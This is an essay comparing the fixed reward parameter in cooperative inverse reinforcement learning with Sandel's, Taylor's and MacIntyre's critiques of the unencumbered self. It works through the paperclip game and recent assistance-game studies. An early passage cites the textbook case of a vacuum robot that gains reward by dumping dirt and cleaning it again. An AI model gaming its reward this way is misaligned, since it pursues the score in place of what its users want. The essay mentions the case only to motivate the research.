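# The Fixed Reward Parameter in Assistance Games and the Communitarian Critique of the Unencumbered Self

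## How an assistance game represents what a person wants

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine acting in the same environment. Both are rewarded according to the person's aims, which only the person knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known version, CIRL, which AI researchers have since used to study how a machine could serve someone whose wishes nobody has fully written down. The reward parameter θ (theta) determines how much the person values each outcome. θ is drawn at random before play begins and stays the same throughout the game.

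Political philosophers may recognize the idea of a player whose aims are settled before the game begins. Michael Sandel, Charles Taylor and Alasdair MacIntyre, whom textbooks usually group as communitarians, objected to liberal theories that picture a person as complete before she has any ties to others. Sandel called this person the unencumbered self. Does θ repeat that picture? If so, would letting θ vary with context, change over time or depend on other people fix the problem, or would it only describe the same person in more detail? The mathematics has to come first, because some features of θ affect how the model works and others are there mostly for convenience.

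### From planning to assistance

CIRL extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of planning in AI. A state describes the world at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs. An action is something the planner can do in a state, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, with higher numbers for better results. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving the MDP means finding a policy that yields the most total reward over time, on average.

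Somebody has to write the reward function that all this takes as input, and people write it badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in which a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine instead watches somebody act and infers the reward function that her actions would maximise.

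IRL has two flaws as a way of helping people. The first is that a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would watch a person get her morning coffee and learn to get coffee for itself. The second, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the human acts efficiently and alone, but a person who knows that a robot is learning from her might well slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is. CIRL deals with both flaws by putting the human and the robot in one game, in which the robot is scored by the human's reward.

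### The definition, and one play of the game

A CIRL game consists of the following items.

- S, the set of world states.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T, the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted.
- Θ and R. Capital theta is the set of reward parameters that the human in this game might have; θ is the one she does have. The reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) turns a state, a pair of actions and a reward parameter into one real number.
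- P₀, a probability distribution over starting points, where a starting point is a pair (s₀, θ): a first state of the world together with a reward parameter.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

The game begins with a random draw of a pair (s₀, θ) from P₀. Both players know P₀, so they agree on which values of θ are likely. Only the human then sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and see what the other did, and the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is added to their score. The robot cannot use this reward to work out θ, because its policy depends only on the states and actions it has seen. The world then moves to a new state and the process repeats.

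The robot assigns a probability to each possible value of the reward parameter θ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when the human acts. The new probability of a given θ is proportional to the old one multiplied by the probability that a human with that θ would have acted as this one did. So the robot needs some model of how people with different aims behave. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both have a reason to because they receive the same score.

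### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's worked example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The parameter θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the human cares about paperclips relative to staples. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1−θ)q to her. She values only paperclips when θ = 1, only staples when θ = 0, and both equally when θ = ½.

The human moves once, making two staples (0,2), one of each (1,1), or two paperclips (2,0). The robot then moves once, and the game ends. It has much more capacity but a different trade-off, and can choose (0,90), (50,50) or (90,0). At the start, the robot regards every θ as equally likely.

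The robot moves last, so we can work out its best choice first. The reward is linear in θ, so the robot's expected reward depends on its belief only through the mean of that belief, m. The expected reward is 90(1−m) for ninety staples, 50 for fifty of each item, and 90m for ninety paperclips. The first two are equal at m = 4/9, and the last two at m = 5/9. The robot should therefore make ninety staples if m is below 4/9, ninety paperclips if m is above 5/9, and fifty of each if m is in between.

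The value of m depends on what the human did and how the robot interprets it. Suppose, as the paper does for illustration, that the human makes two staples when θ is below ⅓, one of each when θ is between ⅓ and ⅔, and two paperclips when θ is above ⅔. A robot that knows this and sees (0,2) concludes that θ is between 0 and ⅓, with every value in that range equally likely, so the mean is 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth an expected 90 × 5/6 = 75, against 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for ninety paperclips, so the robot makes staples.

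The robot would learn something different from the same two staples if a different human had made them. One such human ignores the robot and maximises her own immediate reward, which the paper calls demonstration by an expert. Two staples are worth 2(1−θ) to her and one of each is always worth 1, so she makes two staples whenever θ is below ½, and one of each only if θ is exactly ½. After seeing her choose (0,2), the robot has m = ¼. It still makes ninety staples, but now expects a reward of 67.5 from them.

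If the robot expects an expert of this kind, whether the human should behave like one depends on her total. Ignoring discounting, that total is what she makes plus what the robot makes in response.

| Human makes | Worth to her now | Robot replies | Worth of the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 2(1−θ) | (0,90) | 90(1−θ) | 92(1−θ) |
| (1,1) | 1 | (50,50) | 50 | 51 |
| (2,0) | 2θ | (90,0) | 90θ | 92θ |

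She does best with (1,1) when 51 is at least as large as both 92(1−θ) and 92θ, which means θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. If θ is 0.49, making one of each is worth 1 to her, 0.02 less than making two staples. But it leads the robot to make the mixed batch, worth 50 to her, instead of ninety staples, worth 45.9. The robot has no reason to change its replies once it knows that she plays this way. If she makes two staples, it infers that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and ninety staples is still its best reply. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

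In this example, teaching gains only about 0.27 on a total of 69, averaged over all values of θ. The example shows that expert behaviour can fall short of the best, but a grid-navigation experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the difference can matter. Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, demonstrations designed to inform the robot beat expert demonstrations on all three of the paper's measures.

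Only m changes in this example. The human's θ stays at 0.49 from before she picks up the wire until the robot has finished. In this model, teaching means communicating a number the teacher had from the start.

### Why one planner can stand in for two

Games in which several cooperating players each hold private information are usually impractical to solve exactly, because each player generally has to reason about everything the others may have seen, and the known algorithms take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that CIRL avoids the worst of this difficulty. In their proof, a single coordinator sees whatever both players see and gives each of them a rule at every step. The human's rule has the form "if your θ is this, do that". The coordinator lacks only the value of θ, so the two-player game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning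 problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state. Its hidden state space has size |S| × |Θ|, the number of world states multiplied by the number of reward parameters.

Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. Once the robot has updated that belief on the two players' earlier interaction, the policies can ignore the interaction itself.

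The proof relies on θ being fixed, so that all of the human's private information arrives in one observation at the start. If θ changed during play, she would gain new private information, which the theorem as stated does not cover. Even with the reduction, exact solutions are still intractable in general, according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), because the robot has to plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold.

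### What the definition builds into θ

Five features of the parameter matter for the comparison with the communitarians.

Chance assigns θ to a player. The human in a CIRL game is first of all a position, with a set of actions and a view of the board, and any θ in Θ could have landed there. The optimal pair of policies is even, in the paper's words, the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly "before **H** observes θ". So the human's half of the plan covers every set of ends she might turn out to have, and she settles on it before she learns which ones are hers. (The authors grant that nobody can program a real person to follow such a plan.)

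θ is static. The world state changes from step to step and the robot's belief changes with it, while the reward parameter does not. The authors separate θ from the state in their notation precisely to mark this difference.

Only the human sees θ, and she sees all of it, immediately and without error. The robot has to interpret her aims, which she knows without any interpretation.

θ belongs to one person. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes CIRL as a model of "dyadic" alignment, between one human principal and one robot. This does not make the human selfish. Nothing stops her θ from giving great weight to her neighbour's supply of staples. But it is her weighting, and the neighbour is not a player.

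Finally, θ and R together put every outcome on a single scale. θ can have many parts. In the navigation experiment, it was a list of three or ten weights, one for each feature of the map. R still combines them into one real number, so any two outcomes can be compared. For example, a human whose θ lies strictly between 0 and 1 would always give up some number of staples for one more paperclip.

### Why the authors built it this way

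The central design choice was to make the robot uncertain, and the fixed θ was included as the thing it is uncertain about. Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people cannot necessarily articulate their values, so a machine that acts for them will have to pursue objectives it does not fully know. Hadfield-Menell's thesis supports this by giving general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete representation of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for her. The problem comes from fixing the machine's proxy for her preferences, and it can arise even when the preferences themselves are fixed.

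θ seems to have been made static, private and single for simplicity. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021), in an interview for the podcast AXRP, that he and his co-authors meant CIRL as the simplest base case of an assistance game and wanted to extend the MDP only as much as needed to add a second player. He said the situation people actually face with AI has "multiple people, non-stationary rewards, partial information up the wazoo". He also called assistance games primarily an analytical tool.

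It would be unfair to read the 2016 definition as a theory of the person, because it was a deliberate simplification and several of its omissions were known at the time. But the simplification may stop being justified if researchers build assistants on this base case, because what it leaves out would then matter for the people using them, whatever the original intent.

### Assistance games since 2025

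In most of the recent work the human's goal is still fixed for the length of a game.

For years the games stayed small, with around ten possible values of θ and tasks such as collecting lemons on a grid. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to the building game Minecraft, where θ is a house, specified block by block in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The program samples one at the start of each episode and hides it from the assistant. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. A standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing, since early guesses about an unknown house tend to be wrong and lose points. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the house and the human's next move, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to plan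 the assistant's actions. Paired with a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

This greatly expands what an assistant can infer, but θ is still assigned to the person. If anything, the assignment has become more literal. To train their models of human behaviour, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded people building houses, and they gave the participants their "ends" by overlaying the goal house on the screen as a transparent blueprint.

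Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version for language models, in which θ would be a written description of a task. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have built something close to it. Their assistant holds several hypotheses about what the user intends, each in ordinary language, and asks a question only when the expected improvement from the answer outweighs the trouble of asking. On a household planning benchmark it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for an assistant fine-tuned for the task, with about a fifth of the questions. The format looks far more humane than a number between 0 and 1. Still, the definition draws the user's intent from a prior once, at the beginning, and when she corrects the assistant her correction counts as evidence about what she meant all along. She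 never finds out halfway through that she wants something else. (In the experiments "she" is a language model that the researchers prompted with the true θ.)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the 2016 tuple almost unchanged and ask when the game becomes easy to solve. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two block shapes. If the robot assumes that the human builds as though alone, and starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, then from a certain half-built stage no move of hers will stop it from finishing that shape. If it treats her moves as deliberate signals, a single move can show it which shape she wants. The paperclip example made the same point, but here more of the human's control over the outcome is at stake. As before, her goal is given with the initial state.

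*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, most clearly loosens the assumption of a fixed θ. They study a game of many rounds in which the human may have a different θ in each, but nature fixes the whole sequence before the first round, so the assistant cannot influence what the human will want later. They impose this restriction deliberately, and prove that learning to assist well runs into fundamental limits once the human's preferences can respond to earlier rounds. Models of changing reward have to address that second case, which is arguably closer to life with an assistant. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) relaxes a different assumption by letting both players hold private information about the world, and keeps reward parameters in the reward function.

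Work on human–robot collaboration outside the CIRL definition has been quicker to let goals change. *ColorGrid* (2025) is a test environment in which the human's goal is hidden and changes during play, and a standard multi-agent learning method failed to solve it. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that detects when its human partner has switched goals mid-task and adjusts its help. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), the goals are subtasks, such as "open the oven", that follow one another as the person works.

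A person's ends may not actually change in any of these. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* works from a complete list of possible goals that both players share, so the human only switches between goals already on the list. *ColorGrid* motivates its design with a surgeon who runs into unexpected complications during an operation. She has to change what she does next, but presumably she wants the patient to recover both before and after the complication, so changing course would already be the better choice under a static θ that rewards recovery.

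## What Sandel, Taylor and MacIntyre objected to

We can describe the surgeon who changes course in the middle of an operation as a person who happens, among other things, to want her patient to recover. We can also say that she is a surgeon, and that if she stopped caring whether her patients lived, she would have trouble saying who she was. In the 1970s and 1980s, Sandel, Taylor and MacIntyre each argued that an influential strand of liberal thought allowed only the first kind of description, though they started from different places and meant slightly different things by the objection.

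Other people, usually critics, called Sandel, Taylor and MacIntyre "communitarians", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* entry. MacIntyre wrote that he had never been one. Taylor has identified himself as a liberal, and Sandel uses the word "republican", as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Communitarianism* record. The entry divides communitarian ideas into claims about how to reason about politics, about the nature of the self, and about the value of community. A comparison with θ depends mostly on the claims about the self, which someone could accept without wanting a more communal politics.

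### Sandel: a self that stands behind its ends

Sandel argued against John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who in it they would be. In this imaginary situation, which Rawls called the original position, a "veil of ignorance" hides from each person her wealth, her talents and what she cares about, so nobody can tilt the principles towards her own advantage or her own idea of a good life. Rawls wanted principles of justice that do not rest on any particular view of how to live. He called this the priority of the right over the good.

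Sandel replied in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) and gave a shorter version in "The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self" (1984). *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike, 2003) reprints parts of the book, and *Contemporary Political Theory* (Farrelly, 2004) includes the shorter version. Sandel argues backwards from Rawls's conclusion that the principles of justice come before every end. If they do, then the person they are meant to respect must also come before her ends, because otherwise the principles would ignore something essential about her. So Rawls needs a person whose identity never depends on what she wants or whom she loves.

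"Before" here refers to what makes the self who it is, not to time. Sandel accepts that the unencumbered self can have plenty of purposes and friends, but none of its ends can make it who it is. Its identity is already settled, whatever it wants, and it always stands at some distance from its wants. Its ends are possessions, or in the words of Sandel's book, "mine rather than me".

Sandel retells Rawls's argument about fairness as a series of losses to show how Rawls arrives at such a thin conception of the person. In a caste society, a person's rank is part of who she is. A society of open careers treats rank as an accident but lets her keep the advantages of her upbringing. Fair equality of opportunity tries to cancel those as well. Rawls then points out that even her willingness to work hard depends on luck and family, so her character and eventually her deepest convictions also count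 as part of her circumstances.

To deserve a reward, a person needs some trait that is really hers. The unencumbered self has no such traits, so it cannot deserve rewards. Rawls accepts that nobody morally deserves a high income, yet he also says that criminals have normally done something wrong and that a tendency to crime shows a bad character. Sandel asks why a vandal should deserve to bear the costs of breaking a window if the industriousness of the worker who made it gives the worker no special claim to the benefits. Sandel concedes that Rawls could repair the inconsistency by giving up desert in punishment too, but the person would still have no traits that are really hers.

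Sandel also argues that Rawls's own theory needs a less solitary person. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Rawls defends it partly by arguing that talents are a matter of luck, so society may treat them as a common asset. Sandel replies that even if my talents are not mine in any strong sense, they are not necessarily everybody's. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1984) supplies the missing premise, which is that the owner of the talents would have to be a "we" rather than an "I". Without that premise, the principle uses some people as means to other people's ends, which is Rawls's own objection to utilitarianism. This is a good argument, but it shows only that two parts of Rawls's theory fit badly together, so a libertarian could accept all of it and reject the difference principle.

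Sandel argues from moral experience that real people are not unencumbered. Our loyalties to a family, a people or a republic have force partly because we can't separate living by them from understanding ourselves as the particular people we are. In the 1984 essay, he writes that someone incapable of such attachments would be "wholly without character, without moral depth", rather than ideally free.

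Exactly how strong this claim is remains unclear. A woman who leaves the church she grew up in keeps her memories and her debts, and her friends still recognise her. If her faith was constitutive, in what sense has she become someone else? Sandel says only that such attachments "partly define" a person, and he allows that she can reflect on her history and gain some distance from it, though never a secure one. On the most plausible reading, she could not give up a constitutive tie without having to work out again who she is. This is weaker than saying that she would cease to exist, but it is enough for his purpose, since the unencumbered self could change its religion without having to do this.

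Rawls may never have held the view that Sandel attributes to him. He denied it in 1985, and *Reassessing the Self* (2025) argues that Sandel mistook a hypothetical choice for an account of persons.

### Choosing ends and discovering them

Sandel thinks that the voluntarist view, on which a person acquires her ends by choosing them, fails on its own terms. The view seems natural if ends are possessions, but the unencumbered self has no character to guide its choice, only the desires it happens to find in itself. He concludes that what liberals describe as choosing ends is really "a matching of pre-existing desires, undifferentiated as to worth", with the best means of satisfying them. This would also be a fair description of solving a Markov decision process.

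The alternative is that people discover their ends. As Partisan Review summarises the view, a person with constitutive attachments reflects on which aims are appropriate given her history, her community and the kind of person she is. In the book, Sandel takes this to change what agency is for. The unencumbered self needs a will to choose its ends, but the encumbered self already has more ends and attachments than it can sort out, so it needs self-knowledge to work out who it is.

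The self doesn't have to discover its ends alone. Near the end of the book, Sandel describes a person who is unsure what to do and talks to a friend who knows her well. They try out different descriptions of who she is and what the alternatives would mean for her, and sometimes the friend recognizes the right description first. If ends were only preferences, the friend could supply facts about the options, but could only guess at what the person already knew about her ends.

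Sandel calls the person who discovers her ends a "self-interpreting being", and interpreting a life involves more than reading off a value. The word "discovering" can obscure this because it can suggest that her ends were already complete, which would make her oddly similar to the human in an assistance game, who observes her θ. Two interpretations can both fit the facts of her past and point her in different directions. Sandel doesn't say much about how she should decide between them, and this is probably the least developed part of his account.

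He later applied the same complaint to American politics. *The Politics of Public Identity* (2000) describes freedom as choosing one's own ends as a "consumerist" idea, and traces its rise through arguments about the economy. Louis Brandeis, the reformer and later Supreme Court justice, opposed monopolies partly because they weakened workers' capacity for self-government. Thurman Arnold, who ran antitrust enforcement from 1938, opposed them because of their effect on consumer prices, such as the price of pork chops. Arnold wanted to satisfy the preferences people already had, while Brandeis asked how the economy forms their preferences and character. Sandel thinks politics lost something when it stopped asking how the economy shapes people in this way.

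### Three kinds of community

The book distinguishes three ways people can belong to a community. The differences are easiest to see in a small group, such as the volunteer lifeboat crew of a fishing village.

One member joined because the crew rescues its own members' boats first. She regards the training as a burden and would leave if she could get the same protection with less effort. This is instrumental community, in which people cooperate only to advance their private ends.

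Another crew member enjoys the work, cares about the others and wants the crew to do well for its own sake. Sandel calls this sentimental community and thinks it is the kind Rawls hopes for. It isn't selfish, but the tie consists of feelings among people whose identities were already formed when they joined. If her feelings faded, she would lose something she valued but would still be the same person.

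A third grew up in a family that has always crewed the boat. She didn't exactly decide to join, and when she explains what she owes to people at sea, she also explains who she is. This is constitutive community, which describes what the members are as well as what they have. Cohen (2000), in *Does Communitarianism Require Individual Independence?*, quotes Sandel's description of the tie as "not a relationship they choose" but "an attachment they discover".

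The 1984 essay reduces the three kinds to two, "constitutive as against merely cooperative" community. The unencumbered self can enter any voluntary association, so instrumental and sentimental community presumably both count as cooperative. This contrast hides sentimental community, the case that matters most for a reward function. Pointing out that a person's preferences include the welfare of others doesn't answer Sandel, because the second crew member's preferences include it too.

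Sandel also holds that a self need not coincide with one human body. The Marxism Research Network notes his complaint that Rawls excludes "intersubjective" and "intrasubjective" ways of understanding oneself. In an intersubjective understanding, a group, such as a family or a nation, is the subject that has the ends. In an intrasubjective understanding, one person contains several conflicting selves. A shared subject is a more radical idea than a constitutive tie, since the third crew member could owe her identity to the crew and still be one person with ends of her own.

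### Taylor: what it takes to be able to choose

Taylor's "Atomism" (1979) instead criticizes the view, which he calls atomism, that individuals are self-sufficient apart from society. He finds this view in theories, such as Robert Nozick's, that start from individual rights and hold that any obligation to society still has to be justified, usually by consent.

Taylor starts from the reason we ascribe rights at all. We think that people have a right to choose their religion and that cattle don't, because people can form convictions and we consider that capacity worth respecting. But if it is worth respecting, it is also worth developing, and a person who believes this can't be indifferent to whether she and others develop it. To develop the capacity to choose a way of life, people need a language and a culture in which they know of more than one way to live and argue about which is better.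 They also need institutions, such as universities, law courts and newspapers, that keep the argument going. So anyone who claims the right to choose has an obligation to help sustain such a society, even if she never agreed to that obligation.

A defender of Nozick could tie rights to something simpler, such as the ability to feel pain, which doesn't depend on institutions like universities. That would support a right not to be hurt, but it would hardly explain why choosing one's own life matters so much. She could also say that a good family is enough to raise an independent person. Taylor replies that such families pass on the ideas of a whole civilisation. But how much society people need to become independent is partly an empirical question, which a philosophical essay can't settle.

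"Atomism" also leaves Sandel's question open, because it is about where the capacity to choose comes from and says little about how a person with that capacity stands towards her ends. Suppose a society raised its children to regard all their ends as exchangeable. They would owe this ability to their society, as Taylor says, and they would still be as close to unencumbered selves as people can get.

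### Taylor: desires that are worthy or unworthy

Taylor's earlier essay "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires. An addict, for example, may want to be rid of the craving. Taylor then distinguishes two ways of evaluating a desire.

In weak evaluation, a person asks which of two things she wants more, or how to fit them together. For example, she might want to have lunch and to swim, but be unable to do both at noon. The two desires conflict only because of timing, so if the pool stays open until three, she can have both.

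In strong evaluation, a person judges the desires themselves as worthy or unworthy. A soldier under fire wants to run, and also wants to be brave. Rescheduling would not let him do both, because running away in these circumstances is what he means by cowardice. He can describe one option only by contrasting it with the other. When he calls the options brave or cowardly, noble or base, he is not reporting how strongly he feels, since the urge to run may well be his strongest feeling at that moment.

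People can evaluate the same desire in both ways. Taylor's example is someone who eats too many rich desserts. She may see this as a trade-off between the pleasure of eating and the later pleasures of good health, or she may think it is undignified to be controlled by a craving for cake. A complete record of the desserts she chooses might be the same in both cases, but she would be struggling with different things, and different arguments would move her.

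Taylor uses this distinction against the idea that we choose our most basic ends. Jean-Paul Sartre had described a young man in occupied France who was torn between joining the Resistance and staying with his mother, and concluded that only the young man's own choice could settle the matter. Taylor points out that he faces a dilemma only because both claims already have force for him. If his choice gave them that force, he could end the dilemma by deciding that one of them had none. At most, he chooses between claims that existed before he chose.

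He also doubts that a person can know what she cares about just by looking inward. Her sense of what matters is often confused, and finding better words for it changes it. A man who comes to see his "loyalty" to a friend as a fear of being alone has a new belief about himself, and he will probably also feel differently about the friend. People learn such words, and how to use them, from others. Cohen quotes Taylor's later and more sweeping statement that "One is a self only among other selves". The point about language supports the more modest claim that a person could not have learned to interpret herself without other people, though she may now do some of it better than anyone else.

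### MacIntyre: goods that exist inside a practice

MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) is mainly about why modern moral argument never seems to end, and it discusses the self to explain what virtues are. Chapter 14 defines a practice as a complex, socially established cooperative activity with standards of excellence. People gain the activity's internal goods by trying to meet those standards, and in doing so they extend their idea of what the activity is for. MacIntyre counts chess, farming and architecture as practices, but not noughts and crosses, planting turnips or laying bricks.

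MacIntyre's example is a clever child who has no interest in chess but would like some sweets. An adult offers her sweets for playing once a week, and more if she wins, which is difficult but possible. While she plays only for the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that in time she will come to value what chess itself offers, such as a certain kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and she would then defeat only herself by cheating.

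The sweets are an external good. She could get them in other ways, and nobody else can have the ones she eats. We can't describe the internal goods without mentioning chess or a game like it, and people who have never played are poor judges of them. Internal goods are also shared. When a great player finds a new way to handle an opening, everyone who plays chess benefits, including the opponents who lose to it.

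Before the child knew the rules of chess, she could not have wanted to play a sound endgame, because she had no concept of one. She may always have had a taste for difficult puzzles, and the best defence of fixed preferences is that her general tastes stayed the same and chess gave her a new way to satisfy them. This defence is weaker the more her training shapes what she finds satisfying, and by MacIntyre's definition, practices do shape this.

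### MacIntyre: lives that begin in the middle

Chapter 15 moves from single activities to a whole life. A man digging in his garden may be taking exercise, preparing the ground for winter or pleasing his wife, and his movements could be the same in each case. To know what he is doing, we have to know which of these aims would make him stop if digging no longer served it, and that means placing the digging in a story about his marriage or his garden. MacIntyre thinks that a whole life also has the unity of a story, and that a person can work out what to do only if she can first say which stories she is part of.

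MacIntyre thinks a person does not start the stories she is part of and is at most their co-author. She is somebody's daughter, a citizen of some city and perhaps a member of a profession, and what is good for her has to be good for someone in those roles. The debts and expectations that come with them "constitute the given of my life", as Cohen quotes him. MacIntyre gives the examples of a young German who thinks that being born after 1945 frees him from any moral connection with what the Nazis did to the Jews, and of Americans who say that they never owned slaves. He thinks they are mistaken about themselves, because they treat the self as separable from its history.

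The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes MacIntyre's ideal as a community in which people "simply assume and fulfill socially given roles", and objects that it suits modern societies badly. That may be a fair criticism of his politics, but MacIntyre says explicitly in chapter 15 that a person need not accept the moral limits of the community she was born into. She can rebel against her family's expectations, though her rebellion makes sense only as a rebellion against them. Her roles give her a starting point but leave much open about where she ends up.

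MacIntyre objects to a slightly different liberal view than Sandel does. In a passage that Cohen quotes, MacIntyre says that liberals imagine people identifying their interests "prior to, and independent of, the construction of any moral or social bonds" and then coming together to agree on rules. He is concerned with the order in which a person acquires interests and ties, while Sandel asks whether her ties are part of who she is. These are different questions, because someone could learn all her ends from her community and later come to regard every one of them as separate from who she is.

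### Is it a description or a complaint?

Cohen thinks that Sandel, Taylor and MacIntyre contradict themselves. They say that society makes people what they are, and that liberals are wrong to call people independent. They also complain that modern society is individualistic. But if an individualistic society makes the people in it, then it presumably makes individualists, and the liberal description is correct. The communitarians could say that people have a deeper desire for community. But if that desire doesn't come from society, then part of the self is independent of society after all.

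Sandel comes close to answering Cohen in the 1984 essay, where he says that citizens of a modern state think of themselves as free choosers but find themselves entangled in obligations and dependencies they did not choose. A society can teach people a false picture of themselves, and the picture can do damage without becoming true. On this view, liberal theory correctly describes how people see themselves but is wrong about their situation. Cohen's argument succeeds against anyone who claims that we all secretly want a closer community, but one can object to the liberal picture of the person without claiming that.

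### Five claims in the picture they attacked

Between them, Sandel, Taylor and MacIntyre attack at least five claims about a person and her ends. None of them lists the claims, and probably no liberal has held all five.

| Claim | Sandel | Taylor | MacIntyre |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can identify the person apart from her ends | His main target | Attacks it: some evaluations are part of her identity | Attacks it: she is a character in stories already under way |
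| She chooses her ends | Attacks it: she discovers them by reflection | Attacks it: some claims bind her before she chooses | Attacks it: she starts from roles she inherits |
| She can know her ends without others | Attacks it briefly, with the example of the friend | Attacks it: she interprets herself in a shared language | Attacks it: she learns a practice's goods by taking part |
| Her ends belong to her as a single individual | Attacks it: the subject can be a "we" | Mostly in other work, on goods that people hold in common | Attacks it: internal goods enrich everyone in the practice |
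| Her ends differ only in strength | Agrees with Taylor, without a theory of his own | His main target | Attacks it indirectly, through standards of excellence |

One of these claims can be true of a person while another is false. A girl who inherits her family's feud has not chosen her end, but she may know clearly what it is, and she may be the only one left who cares about it. A convert may have chosen her faith and now be unable to say who she is without it. A model of human values could therefore include one of these claims without another, so we have to check each one separately.

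The list leaves out the claim that a person's ends never change, which is the first thing most people notice about θ, because Sandel's complaint about the unencumbered self was nearly the opposite. He objected that it can always stand back from its ends, examine them and exchange any of them for others, an ability that liberals such as Will Kymlicka have defended as the heart of their view. In this picture, the self behind the ends stays fixed, and no experience can alter it. If anything, the communitarians themselves thought that some ends are hard to change.

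## Whether the model defines the person before her ends

Sandel mainly objected to the claim that we can identify a person apart from her ends, and the definition of a CIRL game appears to identify the human this way. If we changed θ from 0.1 to 0.9, the human, called H in the definition, would want quite different things, but she would still be H, with the same available actions.

The model is even closer to Rawls in its optimal policies, which assume that the players coordinate before the human sees her θ, much as Rawls's parties choose principles before they know their ends. The 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cites no political philosophy, so the comparison must rest on how the two constructions work.

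### Two plans made in ignorance

| | Original position | Optimal policies in CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans | Parties who represent free and equal citizens | The human and the robot, or one coordinator for both |
| What they don't know | Their social position, talents and ends | θ |
| What they know about the odds | Nothing | The probability of each θ |
| What they settle | Principles for society's main institutions | A rule for each player's moves |
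| What they aim at | Terms that each can accept, whoever she turns out to be | The highest reward, averaged over all possible θ |
| What happens once ends are known | The principles limit how people may pursue their ends | The human pursues θ without limit |

Rawls hides people's ends so that nobody can tilt the principles towards her own. Planning before θ is known has a similar effect in the paperclip game, where a human who already knew her θ would have a reason to tilt the plan too. Under the equilibrium policies, the robot makes staples if the human makes two staples, and makes the mixed batch if she makes one staple and one paperclip. A human with θ = 0.49 gets a total of 51 this way. She would get 51.02 if the two signals swapped meanings, because she could then make the two staples she slightly prefers and still get the mixed batch. But the swap would lower the total for a human with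 θ = 0.1 from 82.8 to 82, and would lower the average over all values of θ by about 0.25. Players who coordinate before seeing θ therefore keep the equilibrium meanings, even though a human who turns out to have θ = 0.49 would do slightly better with the swap.

This doesn't wrong her, because the gains and losses fall on different values of θ that one human might have had, and she has only one of them. Rawls's parties, by contrast, have to find terms for citizens who all exist. The two cases are more alike if a company ships one assistant to a million customers and uses the probabilities over θ to describe them. Maximising the average would then trade one customer's interests against another's, which is what Rawls objected to in utilitarianism. The original position would be an alternative way of choosing the code, and a fairer one by Rawls's standards.

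### Why H is not the unencumbered self

Rawls's principles still constrain people after they learn their ends, but the human's policy in CIRL takes θ as an input, so once she has seen θ she acts on it fully. The early coordination gives her only a code she shares with the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that computing the optimal pair of policies is not the same as solving the game, because a real person and a real robot have to find a code without meeting beforehand. The definition of the game would not change if we dropped the early meeting and let the two learn by trial and error.

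H also lacks the unencumbered self's power to stand back from its ends and replace them. None of H's actions changes θ, and the notation has no term for her attitude towards it. In *Liberalism, Republicanism and the Public Philosophy of American Democracy*, Michael Rosen describes two extremes between which Sandel places theories of the self. At one, which Sandel associates with Kant, the self stands back from its desires and chooses among them. At the other, which he associates with Hume, a "radically situated" self has no distance from its experiences and must accept every desire as equally its own. Once play begins, H is much closer to the Humean extreme, since θ determines what she wants.

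The order of the definition does not establish that the person exists before her ends, because game theorists can describe the same random draw in two ways. In one description, a single human exists first and then receives a random θ. In the other, there is a separate possible human for every value of θ, each with her ends from the start, and chance selects one of them. Both descriptions yield the same probabilities, rewards and best policies, so the formalism permits an unencumbered self, who exists before her ends, but no calculation in the game requires one.

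### Rawls's reply

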